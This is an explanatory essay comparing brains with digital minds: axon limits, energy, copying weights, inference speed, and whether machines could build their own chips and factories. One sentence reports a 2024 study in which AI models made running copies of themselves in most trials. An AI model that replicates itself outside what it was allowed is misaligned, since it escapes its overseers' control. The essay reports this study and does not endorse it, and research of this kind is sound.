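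Wider axons carry signals faster but take up more space. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* explains that speed is roughly proportional to width in axons with myelin, so doubling the width roughly doubles the speed but quadruples the volume. If every axon were wider, the neurons would be further apart and signals would have further to travel. Larger brains have a few wider axons, but *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* reports that these don't fully make up for the extra distance between the two hemispheres. Most axons are about the same width in all the species compared.

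### Noisy channels

Brains could fit more connections into the same space if axons were thinner, but noise limits how thin they can be. Heat makes ion channels open and close at random. In a very thin axon, less of the current escapes along the fibre than in a thick one, so a single channel that stays open long enough can set off a false signal.

Faisal and Laughlin (2002) simulated this in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*. Below a width of about 0.1 micrometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre), a single channel could trigger a signal, and the simulated axons fired more than five times a second with no input. Halving or doubling the density of channels made little difference. Faisal, Laughlin and John White published a fuller study in 2005 with models of rat and squid axons. *Axon size matters* reports that the rate of false signals rose exponentially as the axons became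 thinner. The thinnest axons that anatomists have found are about 0.1 micrometres wide, which matches the limit in the models.

Noise affects slightly thicker axons too. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, modelled a fibre 0.2 micrometres wide, the average for one common type in the cerebellum. Over two millimetres, the random variation in the timing of signals grew from about 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds, and the information each signal carried fell from 3.5 bits to 2.6. These results come from models because recording from such thin fibres is very difficult, but they are more believable because the minimum width found in models matches the anatomy.

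Accurate thinking is possible with noisy parts. In the discussion after his lecture, von Neumann considered a machine that makes one error in every 10^10 operations, and so would make about a hundred errors on a problem that takes 10^12 operations. If three such machines compare results after every operation and accept the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result falls to about one in 33 million. Brains can likewise gain accuracy by combining the signals of many neurons, but this takes more space and energy.

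### Size and food

A brain also has to fit inside an animal that can be born and feed itself. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn introduced the "obstetrical dilemma", the idea that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but giving birth to large-headed babies requires a wide one. He suggested that human babies are therefore born immature, with much of their brain growth still to come.

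Researchers still disagree about the details. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (2026) finds that some other primates have an even tighter fit between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* (2026) studies Neanderthal pelvises and suggests that the main conflict may have been between childbirth and supporting the organs above the pelvic floor, with walking less important. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends a broader version of the idea that includes such factors. In all these accounts, the birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head but does not set a fixed maximum for the adult brain.

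Elephants show that brains much larger than ours can grow, but that size alone doesn't make a brain more intelligent. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That left only about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while the human cerebral cortex alone has around 16 billion.

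Animals also have to eat enough to run their brains. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the brain's power use at 15 to 25 watts. At 20 watts, it needs about 400 kilocalories a day, around a fifth of what an adult eats. That is little power for what the brain does, but a hunter-gatherer whose brain used twice as much would have had to find another 400 kilocalories every day, even during famines. Faster and more reliable neurons would increase the brain's energy use because, as *Solving difficult problems creatively* explains, they have to be larger, and larger neurons use energy less efficiently.

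### Would a better brain already have evolved?

Vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years, and intelligence is often useful. If a much better brain were possible, we might expect natural selection to have produced one by now. This is the strongest objection to the third premise of the argument from the brain, that the brain is not the best thinker physics allows.

The thinnest axons are about as thin as they can be without constant false signals, so evolution does seem to have reached a limit in this respect. But the limit applies to fibres that carry signals using ion channels. Metal wires and optical fibres have no ion channels, and they never competed with axons during evolution. Even if a brain were the best possible arrangement of cells, some other arrangement of matter could still be better.

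Natural selection also limits brains because it favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring. A brain that solves harder problems can lose out to one that needs less food or matures sooner. Zador compares two imaginary species that reach the same ability as adults. Members of one can do almost everything at birth, while members of the other need a month of learning. The first will usually outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only if it eventually leads to better performance or if conditions change too quickly for instinct to keep up. Animals have rarely needed to prove theorems, so there was little direct selection for that ability.

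Evolution's search was enormous but restricted. Zador estimates that evolution has tested countless quadrillions of individuals. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*, the computer scientist Blake Richards calls evolution a "brute-force optimization algorithm" and "not an intelligent designer". Every individual it tested was made of cells and had parents that survived long enough to breed. Modern humans have also existed for only a few hundred thousand years, so selection has had little time to perfect whatever is distinctive about their thinking.

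These replies refute the claim that a better thinker would have evolved if one were possible, but they don't prove that one is possible. The evidence for greater speed is direct, because wires carry signals millions of times faster than axons. The evidence for better quality of thought is much weaker, because nobody has shown that some unreachable wiring diagram would reason better than a human brain.

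### Features that only look like flaws

Not every difference between a brain and a computer is a defect in the brain. The small human genome, for example, may be an advantage. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so human DNA could have been much longer. But simple, general wiring rules are more likely to work in new situations than a detailed plan suited to the past. Neil Lawrence has a similar idea, that slow communication forces people to form abstractions.

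Zador and other researchers developed the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), which treats the genome as a compressed version of a neural network's weights. They found that compressing a network this way favours simple circuits that the network can reuse and adapt when conditions change.

Slow axons may also be a sensible compromise between speed and space. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis* found that signals don't take longer over longer routes, because longer connections tend to be faster. Brains seem to use fast, bulky fibres for long connections and thinner, slower ones elsewhere. Replacing every axon with a faster one would waste space and could disrupt circuits that depend on signals arriving together.

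Zador goes further and argues that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match human abilities. An aeroplane flies faster and higher than any bird, he says, but it can't dive into the water and catch a fish. In 2019 he supported this by pointing out that neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since made that evidence out of date. He may still be right that built-in structure makes learning faster.

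If so, engineers can add the structure without growing anything. Nikhil Bhattasali, a student in Zador's laboratory, gave a simulated worm a network of about two dozen neurons based on part of the wiring of *C. elegans*. The simulated worm learned to swim much faster with the real animal's wiring than without it.

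## What does a mind gain from being software that can be copied?

A computer can copy everything a neural network has learned, because the network's weights are a list of numbers, whereas people have to teach their children what they know.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys what a mind might gain from running on a computer. Genewein and colleagues (2026) and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* give similar lists. The main advantages are exact copying, backup, moving to better hardware, sharing what one copy learns with the rest, editing, larger memory and greater speed. Today's systems have some of these in full and others only in part.

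### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explains that exact copying is possible because manufacturers build digital chips so precisely that the same program does the same thing on physically different machines. This takes a lot of energy, but it means that a model can outlast any computer it runs on, so Hinton calls such a model immortal.

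The alternative is analog computation, in which physical quantities such as voltages represent numbers directly. The current through a component equals the voltage multiplied by the component's conductance, so a single component can multiply two numbers using very little energy. No two components are exactly alike. A learning algorithm can work around the differences, and even exploit them, but the settings it finds then suit only one device. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), the energy savings come from using the hardware's own physics instead of imitating it digitally, so it is hard to save the energy without depending on one device.

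Hinton calls computation mortal when the knowledge dies with the hardware, as it does in brains. A new analog machine could still learn from an old one by adjusting itself until their outputs matched, but Hinton describes this as slow and painful.

The advantage therefore comes from digital design, not from manufacturing as such. What an analog silicon chip has learned could be lost when the chip fails, just as a brain's knowledge is lost when it dies. Engineers who want the brain's low energy use may have to give up exact copying.

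### Sending a mind down a cable

Suppose a model has one terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A network link that carries 100 gigabits a second can transmit them in 80 seconds.

Speech is much slower. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that human languages convey about 39 bits a second on average, so reading out the terabyte would take about 6,500 years. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that this rate is the information in each syllable multiplied by the number of syllables a second. The 17 languages in the study carry between 5 and 8 bits a syllable, but those with less information per syllable tend to be spoken faster, so their overall rates are similar.

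This comparison understates human teaching a little. Teachers don't need to describe every synapse, and a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the subject. Students also learn by watching and practising. Developers can often shrink a model's weights considerably with little loss, so some of the terabyte is redundant. But even if only a thousandth of it mattered, speaking that part aloud would take six and a half years without a break, and the listener would not become an exact copy.

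Exact copying of AI models is already routine. AI companies run many copies of the same model at once, and anyone with enough storage can download a model whose developer publishes the weights. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training so they can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The same weights can run on newer chips, although small differences in how chips round numbers can slightly change the output.

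Sotala describes another use for saved states, which Carl Shulman suggested. Someone could copy an emulated human while it was rested and motivated, then replace it with the saved copy whenever it grew tired. Language models already do something similar, since each new conversation can start from the same saved weights.

### Every running copy needs hardware

A stored copy of a digital mind cannot run without chips and power. Sotala notes that a human child takes two or three decades to become productive and costs over $200,000 to raise in the United States, while a digital mind needs only suitable hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could increase its number of artificial researchers twentyfold within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Both options require chips that have already been made.

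*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a formula for how many minds a society could run. Without its adjustment for population, it is

N = (f × P × η × φ) / (C × PUE)

P is the society's total power supply, f is the share that goes to computing, η is the number of operations a computer performs per joule, and φ is the share of computing devoted to AI. C is the number of operations per second that one brain-equivalent needs, and PUE is the data centre's overhead for cooling and other equipment. The estimate for 2025 is tens of millions of brain-equivalents, but it could be wrong by a factor of 30 to 100, largely because nobody knows C. It covers only raw computing capacity, and nobody has a program that would turn this capacity into human-level minds.

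### Sharing what copies learn

Copies of a neural network can pool their learning in three steps:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy studies different data and calculates how its weights should change to reduce its errors.
3. The computers average the changes, weight by weight, and every copy applies the average.

Each copy has then learned something from all the data. The method works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. It would not work on two brains, even with perfect instruments, because their synapses don't match up one to one. Hinton thinks this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. According to the summary of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, it makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

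Developers use this method all the time in training but much less afterwards, because a released language model usually keeps its weights fixed. If one copy discovers something useful in a conversation, the others don't learn it unless the developer trains them on a record of the conversation or gives them access to notes. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, beyond what fits in a model's current context, as a large open problem.

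They also warn that records of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and prescribes a drug, but the record contains only the prescription. A model trained on many such records learns that patients who receive the drug usually have the disease it treats. If the model then prescribes the drug, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has the disease.

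Sotala imagined minds exchanging individual skills as self-contained modules. Developers can do a limited version of this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model performs a particular kind of task. An adapter generally works only with the model it was trained for.

### Editing and memory

Sotala suggests that a digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, modify each one differently, test them all and keep the best. Better algorithms can improve performance more than better hardware. On a production-planning benchmark he cites, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

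Today's AI systems are easy to change but hard to change precisely. A developer can read every weight in a language model without knowing what most of them do, and trying to correct one fact can disturb others. Developers therefore do most editing by training the model further and then testing it to see what changed. Sotala recognized that many of the advantages on his list depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. If they aren't, trial and error could still improve them, but more slowly.

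Memory is a clearer advantage. Genewein and colleagues point out that language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorized large parts of the internet. No person can do either. Using this material well is harder, and models still sometimes miss a relevant passage in a long document.

### Ten thousand times faster?

Sotala calculates that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month on them every year. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate a far larger advantage, 10,000 times human speed, even after allowing a thousand transistor steps in a row for each neural spike.

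The thousand steps are a deliberately generous allowance. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* starts with a crude model of the brain in which each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits calculate which neurons fire next. These circuits would run at the full speed of their transistors, but they couldn't learn and would ignore differences in how spikes rise and fall. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow for a pulse whose strength changes a thousand times along its route, with each change depending on the one before.

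Working out whether a neuron fires would take further steps, but probably not well over a thousand in a row. If it took a thousand, the machine would still be 5,000 times faster than a person. It would lose its lead only if each spike took ten million steps. The estimate could therefore be far off about neurons and still be right about what physics allows.

Moving data is a bigger problem. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second has 10 milliseconds between spikes. A machine 10,000 times faster would have one microsecond. A signal can travel about 200 metres along a cable in that time, so the whole machine would have to fit inside a building. Fetching a number from a computer's main memory takes roughly a tenth of a microsecond, which leaves time for only about ten fetches in a row. Yudkowsky and Soares's circuit could avoid many of these fetches by building the brain's rules into its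 wiring, but ordinary AI chips keep their weights in separate memory. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* warns that memory and the links between chips can make a brain simulation slower than its raw computing power suggests. Over the past two decades, computing power has also grown faster than the speed of memory or of these links.

A language model can write only as fast as its chips can read its weights from memory. Suppose a model has a terabyte of weights spread across eight chips, each able to read eight terabytes a second, about as fast as leading AI chips in 2025. Together, the chips can read all the weights 64 times a second. If the model needs every weight for each token, it can write at most 64 tokens, or about 48 words, a second. A person speaking at 160 words a minute says about 2.7 words a second, so the model could be up to about 18 times faster.

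Many commercial models write tens to hundreds of tokens a second. Some save time by reading only part of their weights for each token, and some systems do so by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. Specialized hardware can run some models at over 1,000 tokens a second, nearly 300 times the speed of speech. That is far short of 10,000 times, although writing speed is only a rough measure of thinking speed in both people and machines.

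Faster arithmetic alone would not help. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) explains this with the roofline model, which compares the operations a task needs per byte moved with the operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to move a byte. If each weight takes up one byte, a model writing a single reply performs about two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 4 × 10^15 operations and reads 8 × 10^12 bytes a second could perform 500 per byte, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

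The same chips could use that idle capacity to write about 250 replies at once, because each reading of the weights can serve all of them. The real number is often lower, since each conversation needs its own memory. So existing hardware is much better at running more copies of a mind than at making one copy think faster.

### Many copies of one mind

Whether more copies help depends on the work. Sotala explains the limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a task can be split among n processors, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

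1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 5 percent of a task can't be divided, 10,000 copies would finish it only about 20 times faster than one copy. A long proof in which each step depends on the one before would gain even less. Extra copies can still tackle a larger problem in the same time, or try more approaches to the same problem.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Von Neumann's method of taking a majority vote among three machines works well if their errors are independent. If each machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so voting can remove occasional slips, but not a false belief that training has put into every copy.

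Developers could get more varied opinions from copies by training them differently. Genewein and colleagues expect that an AI could become a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated experience, and that its owners could then copy it as needed. However, averaging the copies' weights to share what they have learned becomes less useful as those weights diverge. A group of digital minds would therefore have to give up some ease of sharing to get the variety of opinion that a human research field already has.

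Another objection is that large groups of intelligent agents already exist. Sotala cites James Bach's argument that companies and universities are more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them more powerful still without changing what kind of thing they are. Sotala replies that an organization can hire more people but can't make them think faster or redesign their minds, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows.

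ASI doesn't have to be a new kind of thing, though Bach may be right about the kind. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working together. Copies no better than one expert each could together qualify if the work could be divided well among them, but they would fail on any problem that needed an idea none of them could have.

### Could slow communication be an advantage?

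Neil Lawrence's argument that machines may lack useful abstractions because they communicate so easily rests on a ratio. In *Living Together* (2017), he calls it the "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

He estimates that a desktop computer does about 10^10 operations a second and communicates 10^9 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person he uses 10^18 operations a second, an estimate of what simulating a brain would take, and about 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10^16.

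Lawrence's talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence* compares people's limited ability to communicate their thoughts to the condition of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke. Bauby wrote a book by blinking to choose letters, at two minutes a word, or about six bits a minute. An ordinary speaker communicates about 2,000 bits a minute, a tiny fraction of what the brain computes. Lawrence (2026) estimates that a person would need five billion years to communicate one second of the brain's calculations, while a computer would need 20 minutes to communicate one second of its own. His 2017 figures imply about 300 million years for the person. The inputs to these estimates are rough, but the person takes vastly longer than the computer under either one.

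People get around the bottleneck by building detailed models of one another. Lawrence gives the example of a man who comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He knows her mother has been seriously ill, so he goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realizes he knows what has happened. He can tell her so much without speaking only because they understand each other so well.

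Language models weaken the argument. In his talk, Lawrence said that a computer could not understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". Current models can explain what it implies, but they learned from text that people wrote under the limits he describes. They may still be unable to form equally useful abstractions themselves.

The embodiment factor also depends on the hardware. For an AI chip that performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second and has a 400-gigabit network link, the factor is 10,000, which is a thousand times that of Lawrence's desktop computer but still far below a person's. If a narrow channel encourages better abstractions, engineers can build one into a machine. Zador and his colleagues did something similar when they compressed a network's weights through an artificial genome. Engineers could remove the restriction after the machine had learned the abstractions,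 whereas people would still be limited to speaking at 39 bits a second.

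## Can computers reproduce their own hardware?

A developer can copy a model's weights to another computer in a minute or two, but no computer can build another computer. Bacteria, however, routinely build other bacteria. *E. coli* can use water, sugar and a few mineral salts to make every part of a second bacterium, including the parts that build other parts. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in 2024 that one AI model made a running copy of itself in 50 percent of trials and another did so in 90 percent, but both used hardware that people had already built.

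Computers depend on people to build and repair them. Von Neumann's self-copying machine had a supply of ready-made parts. A computer that reproduced itself from raw materials would also have to make the parts, and the chip is the hardest one to make.

### What one advanced chip requires

Turning silicon into a finished chip takes 1,000 to 1,500 steps, according to *Testimony of David Isaacs* (2025), given to the US Senate by a vice-president of the American chip industry's trade association. The silicon typically must be more than 99.999999999 percent pure. A typical chip factory, or fab, contains about 1,200 machines that cost millions of dollars each. It also needs hundreds of chemicals, gases and other materials, and its supply chain can involve thousands of companies. Isaacs cites a 2020 industry estimate that a chip could cross borders 70 or more times before it reaches a customer. A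 new fab can take more than five years to become fully operational.

The machines that print the circuits are especially hard to make. For the finest patterns they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which no lamp can produce. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how its machines fire a laser at tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum, 60,000 times a second. Each droplet explodes into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors made of more than 100 layers. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

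The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). A machine of its newest type costs about $380 million and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*). Intel's first arrived in more than 250 crates, which filled 43 freight containers.

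Even ASML makes only part of each machine. ASML says about 80 percent of its materials and components come from other companies. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Chipmaking machines also contain chips, so making new chips requires existing ones.

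### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-replicating system can make without outside supply. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a NASA design study, applies the idea to materials and assembly techniques as well as parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) divides the problem into matter, energy and information. The system must shape every material it is made of, power the work, and control all the steps. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough.

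Closing the gaps is difficult because closing one can create others. If a factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a machine that makes them. But that machine also has parts, and the factory may need more machines to make those. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly states its own letter counts, where changing one number changes the letters to be counted.

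Freitas and Merkle know of no law or logical principle that rules out 100 percent closure. A century ago, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close for cars, which it made from iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines, fields and plantations. The complex did not make copies of itself, but Freitas and Merkle also quote a broader argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, or they would not exist.

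That argument works better for the whole world than for one country today. Isaacs cites an estimate that American suppliers can't meet the chip industry's needs for about 60 percent of its critical inputs. But the world's factories have no outside supplier, so together they make all their own parts. They also depend on millions of workers, and critics have objected that an economy that needs people doesn't prove that machines can reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes its entire structure is self-replicating even if people control it. The disagreement is partly about how to define self-replication. The world economy shows that known manufacturing methods can achieve closure of matter and energy, though not that machines can do all the work.

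Freitas and Merkle note that computer viruses contain all the information needed to copy themselves. But a virus needs a computer to carry out its instructions, just as Pan's AI models did.

### Why the last one percent matters

Studies of manufacturing in space have estimated that particular systems could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. Engineers call the parts that a system can't make for itself "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that animals have to eat because their bodies can't make them, such as vitamin C for humans.

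A small gap becomes a large one if the system keeps growing. Suppose a factory makes 99 percent of its own mass and imports the rest. It builds a second factory, the two build two more, and so on. After n doublings, the total imports are

imports = (1 − c) × (2^n − 1) × M

Here c is closure, written as a fraction, and M is the mass of the first factory. Twenty doublings make the system about a million times larger. At 99 percent closure, imports total about 10,500 times the starting mass, so a 1,000-tonne factory would need more than ten million tonnes of imported parts. At 96 percent closure, it would need four times as much. To keep total imports below the mass of the first factory, closure would have to be higher than 99.9999 percent.

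The outside supplier also limits how fast the system can grow. If it can deliver only a fixed tonnage each year, a system with 99 percent closure can add at most 100 times that tonnage each year. Once the system reaches that limit, it grows by the same amount every year instead of exponentially.

Mass can be misleading, because some of the lightest parts are the hardest to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine for making microchips weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product. At least at first, a factory on the Moon would do better to import a few ounces of chips than to build many tons of equipment to make them. Importing chips is a good plan for a factory that makes solar panels or steel, but it would not work for computers that had to reproduce without help, because the chips do the computing.

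### Twenty doublings

Twenty doublings make a population about a million times larger. With plenty of rich food, *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, so this takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. A factory that took a year to build a copy of itself would need 20 years.

Bacteria can't keep up that pace for long. At that rate, the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours, but real colonies run out of food or space long before then. Their growth then depends on how quickly they can get more. Self-replicating factories would be limited in the same way by their supply of ore, energy and land.

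A factory that copies itself would start out much larger than a bacterium. A million bacteria weigh about a millionth of a gram, while a million 1,000-tonne factories would weigh a billion tonnes, roughly half as much as all the steel the world makes in a year. So a machine that reproduces thousands of times more slowly than a bacterium could still transform an economy within a few decades, if it had enough materials.

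### Could robots close the loop?

The world's factories already make all their own parts, with people supplying the labour and the decisions. If AI could make the decisions and robots could do the physical work, factories could build more factories without people. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion" in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, then replace them with robots, and eventually build with molecular-scale machines. They estimate that a fully automated system using existing physical technology could reproduce itself about once a year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources would set.

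AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also do physical labour by operating robots, because a person can already steer a robot from a desk. This assumes that the robot's body is good enough. Human hands are hard to imitate, and Tesla's current humanoid robot has roughly 50 actuators (motors or other devices that produce movement) in each hand. But better software can compensate for simpler hands. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) mentions a company whose robots do high-precision tasks with plain grippers.

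Living things are more direct proof that physical systems can build copies of themselves. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that can double their numbers in less than a day. Each one contains ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, which can make almost any protein given the right instructions.

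Algae show that a very small system can reproduce from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. But an alga only has to make what it needs, which doesn't include ultra-pure silicon or lasers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that proteins can build things out of other materials. Enzymes help to make bone and wood, for instance, and engineers might use ribosomes to make tools that build with materials stronger than protein.

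### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the most ambitious version of this idea in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed mechanosynthesis, in which tiny machines hold reactive molecules and bring them together at precise positions, rather than letting them collide at random as in ordinary chemistry. In principle, such machines could build diamond-like materials atom by atom, as well as more machines.

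Machines that build by placing individual atoms could reproduce very quickly, if they worked. Freitas and Merkle consider a design for a robotic arm of about four million atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would assemble its own mass in about four seconds, while a conventional chipmaking machine would need 24 days to make its own mass in chips. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Drexler's more cautious figure for a complete factory, which would double every hour. Nobody has built the arm or the factory, so their speeds are calculations.

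Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work. A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, so a machine would need several "fingers" to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without holding every atom, by bringing the right molecules together in the right position. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and that chemistry in water can't make steel or silicon crystals. He argued that without enzymes, pushing two molecules together would not reliably produce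 the intended reaction. Drexler maintained that mechanical positioning could work in a vacuum if engineers chose suitable reactions.

Experiments have since weakened Smalley's general objection. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and replace it with another, by mechanical contact alone. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, though it took hours to add each one. Both results are far from a machine that could reproduce itself, which would need a whole set of reliable reactions and would have to carry them out millions of times with very few errors. The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet predict which reactions would be possible, or how fast and accurate they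 would be.

Neither man won the debate outright. Ribosomes are molecular machines that build other molecular machines in water, so that kind of assembly is possible. Nobody has built Drexler's dry, diamond-like version or shown that it is impossible. The case for machine self-replication should not rest on it, because ordinary factories are a much better-tested way to make computers.

### The whole economy has to grow

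The critics' best argument is that nobody can greatly increase the output of one advanced product without also increasing the output of all its components. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that robot factories could build more robot factories until they covered the Nevada desert. *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, an essay in Nautilus, objects that robots would have to mine and transport the ore for these factories, but those robots would have to come from factories built with ore that robots had mined. Expanding production this way means changing the whole economy, and whatever work people still have to do will be slow.

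This is a strong objection to a sudden explosion, because the scarcest essential part limits growth. A humanoid robot, for example, needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present supply of the scarcest types is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. They think suppliers could increase production 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand rose sharply, because making reducers requires only micrometre precision and no clean rooms.

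Chips are much harder, since they must be made to nanometre precision. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, and is looking for ways to increase capacity by more than the 30 percent it had already planned for 2028. If its capacity grew by 30 percent every year, it would double about every 2.6 years, and 20 doublings would take more than half a century. Construction time is another obstacle. If each fab took five years to build, an industry that doubled every year would always need about 31 fabs under construction for every one in operation.

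Supporters of the industrial explosion reasonably reply that economies have reorganized quickly before. During the Second World War, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière put its growth at 4.65 times a year, although building it took four years even with enormous government spending. Car factories switched to making military vehicles, and American fighter plane output, which had been growing by a quarter each year, began to nearly triple annually. AI-directed robots could also work in mines, power stations and machine shops, so the supply of labour would grow along with the demand for parts.

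The war does not show how long growth could continue at that rate, because it relied on existing factories and skilled workers, and production fell as soon as the demand disappeared. An economy of robots would also have to keep expanding its slowest industries. But the Nautilus essay only denies that a robot revolution can happen within a few years. It predicts that one will come "eventually", after decades at best, which is compatible with machines being able to reproduce their hardware.

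### Robots and chip plants in 2026

Industrial robot arms already work on the production lines that make other arms, and the International Federation of Robotics expects companies to install 619,000 industrial robots in 2026, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026). But people still design and staff the factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, plus up to about 40,000 more to build the plants. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and most went to research or marketing because they couldn't yet do much useful work.

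Chip plants are further along. Samsung wants to run its plants without workers by 2030, and TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel have similar plans, according to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026). Samsung reports about 85 percent fewer production staff and nearly 90 percent fewer breakdowns on the packaging lines it has already converted. Packaging, which puts finished chips into protective cases, is easier than making the chips, and these lines are a small part of the company's operations.

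A strike at Samsung in the spring of 2026 gave a rough test of how much chip production still depends on people. Production fell by more than half on the most labour-intensive lines, which make chips for other companies, but by only 18 percent at the highly automated memory plants. The smaller figure may understate the memory plants' dependence on people, because a plant can run for a while on maintenance that workers did before the strike.

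Maintenance is harder to automate than production. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Samsung had formed a team to develop robots for its fabs. The robots' first job will probably be routine maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. ASML uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults, but it says its EUV machines "still rely heavily on human expertise". Even a chip plant with no workers would not be self-replicating, because people elsewhere would still make its equipment and build the next plant.

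### Does a superintelligence need to build itself?

Reproducing and thinking are different abilities, and Freitas and Merkle concluded that reproducing is the simpler one. They compared the memory each would need. The instructions for a wide range of self-replicating systems, from computer programs to living things, take at most about 10^12 bits, and often far fewer, while many estimates of the human brain's storage run from 10^13 to 10^15 bits. Life on Earth also began reproducing billions of years before anything reached human intelligence. Freitas and Merkle concluded that engineers would probably build basic self-replicating machines long before they built an AI.

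Machines have developed in nearly the opposite order from living things. Computers can now hold conversations and prove theorems, but none can make a chip from sand. The number of bits needed to describe something is a poor guide to how hard it is to manufacture. AI developers also never needed a computer that could build itself, because factories staffed by people were already producing computers.

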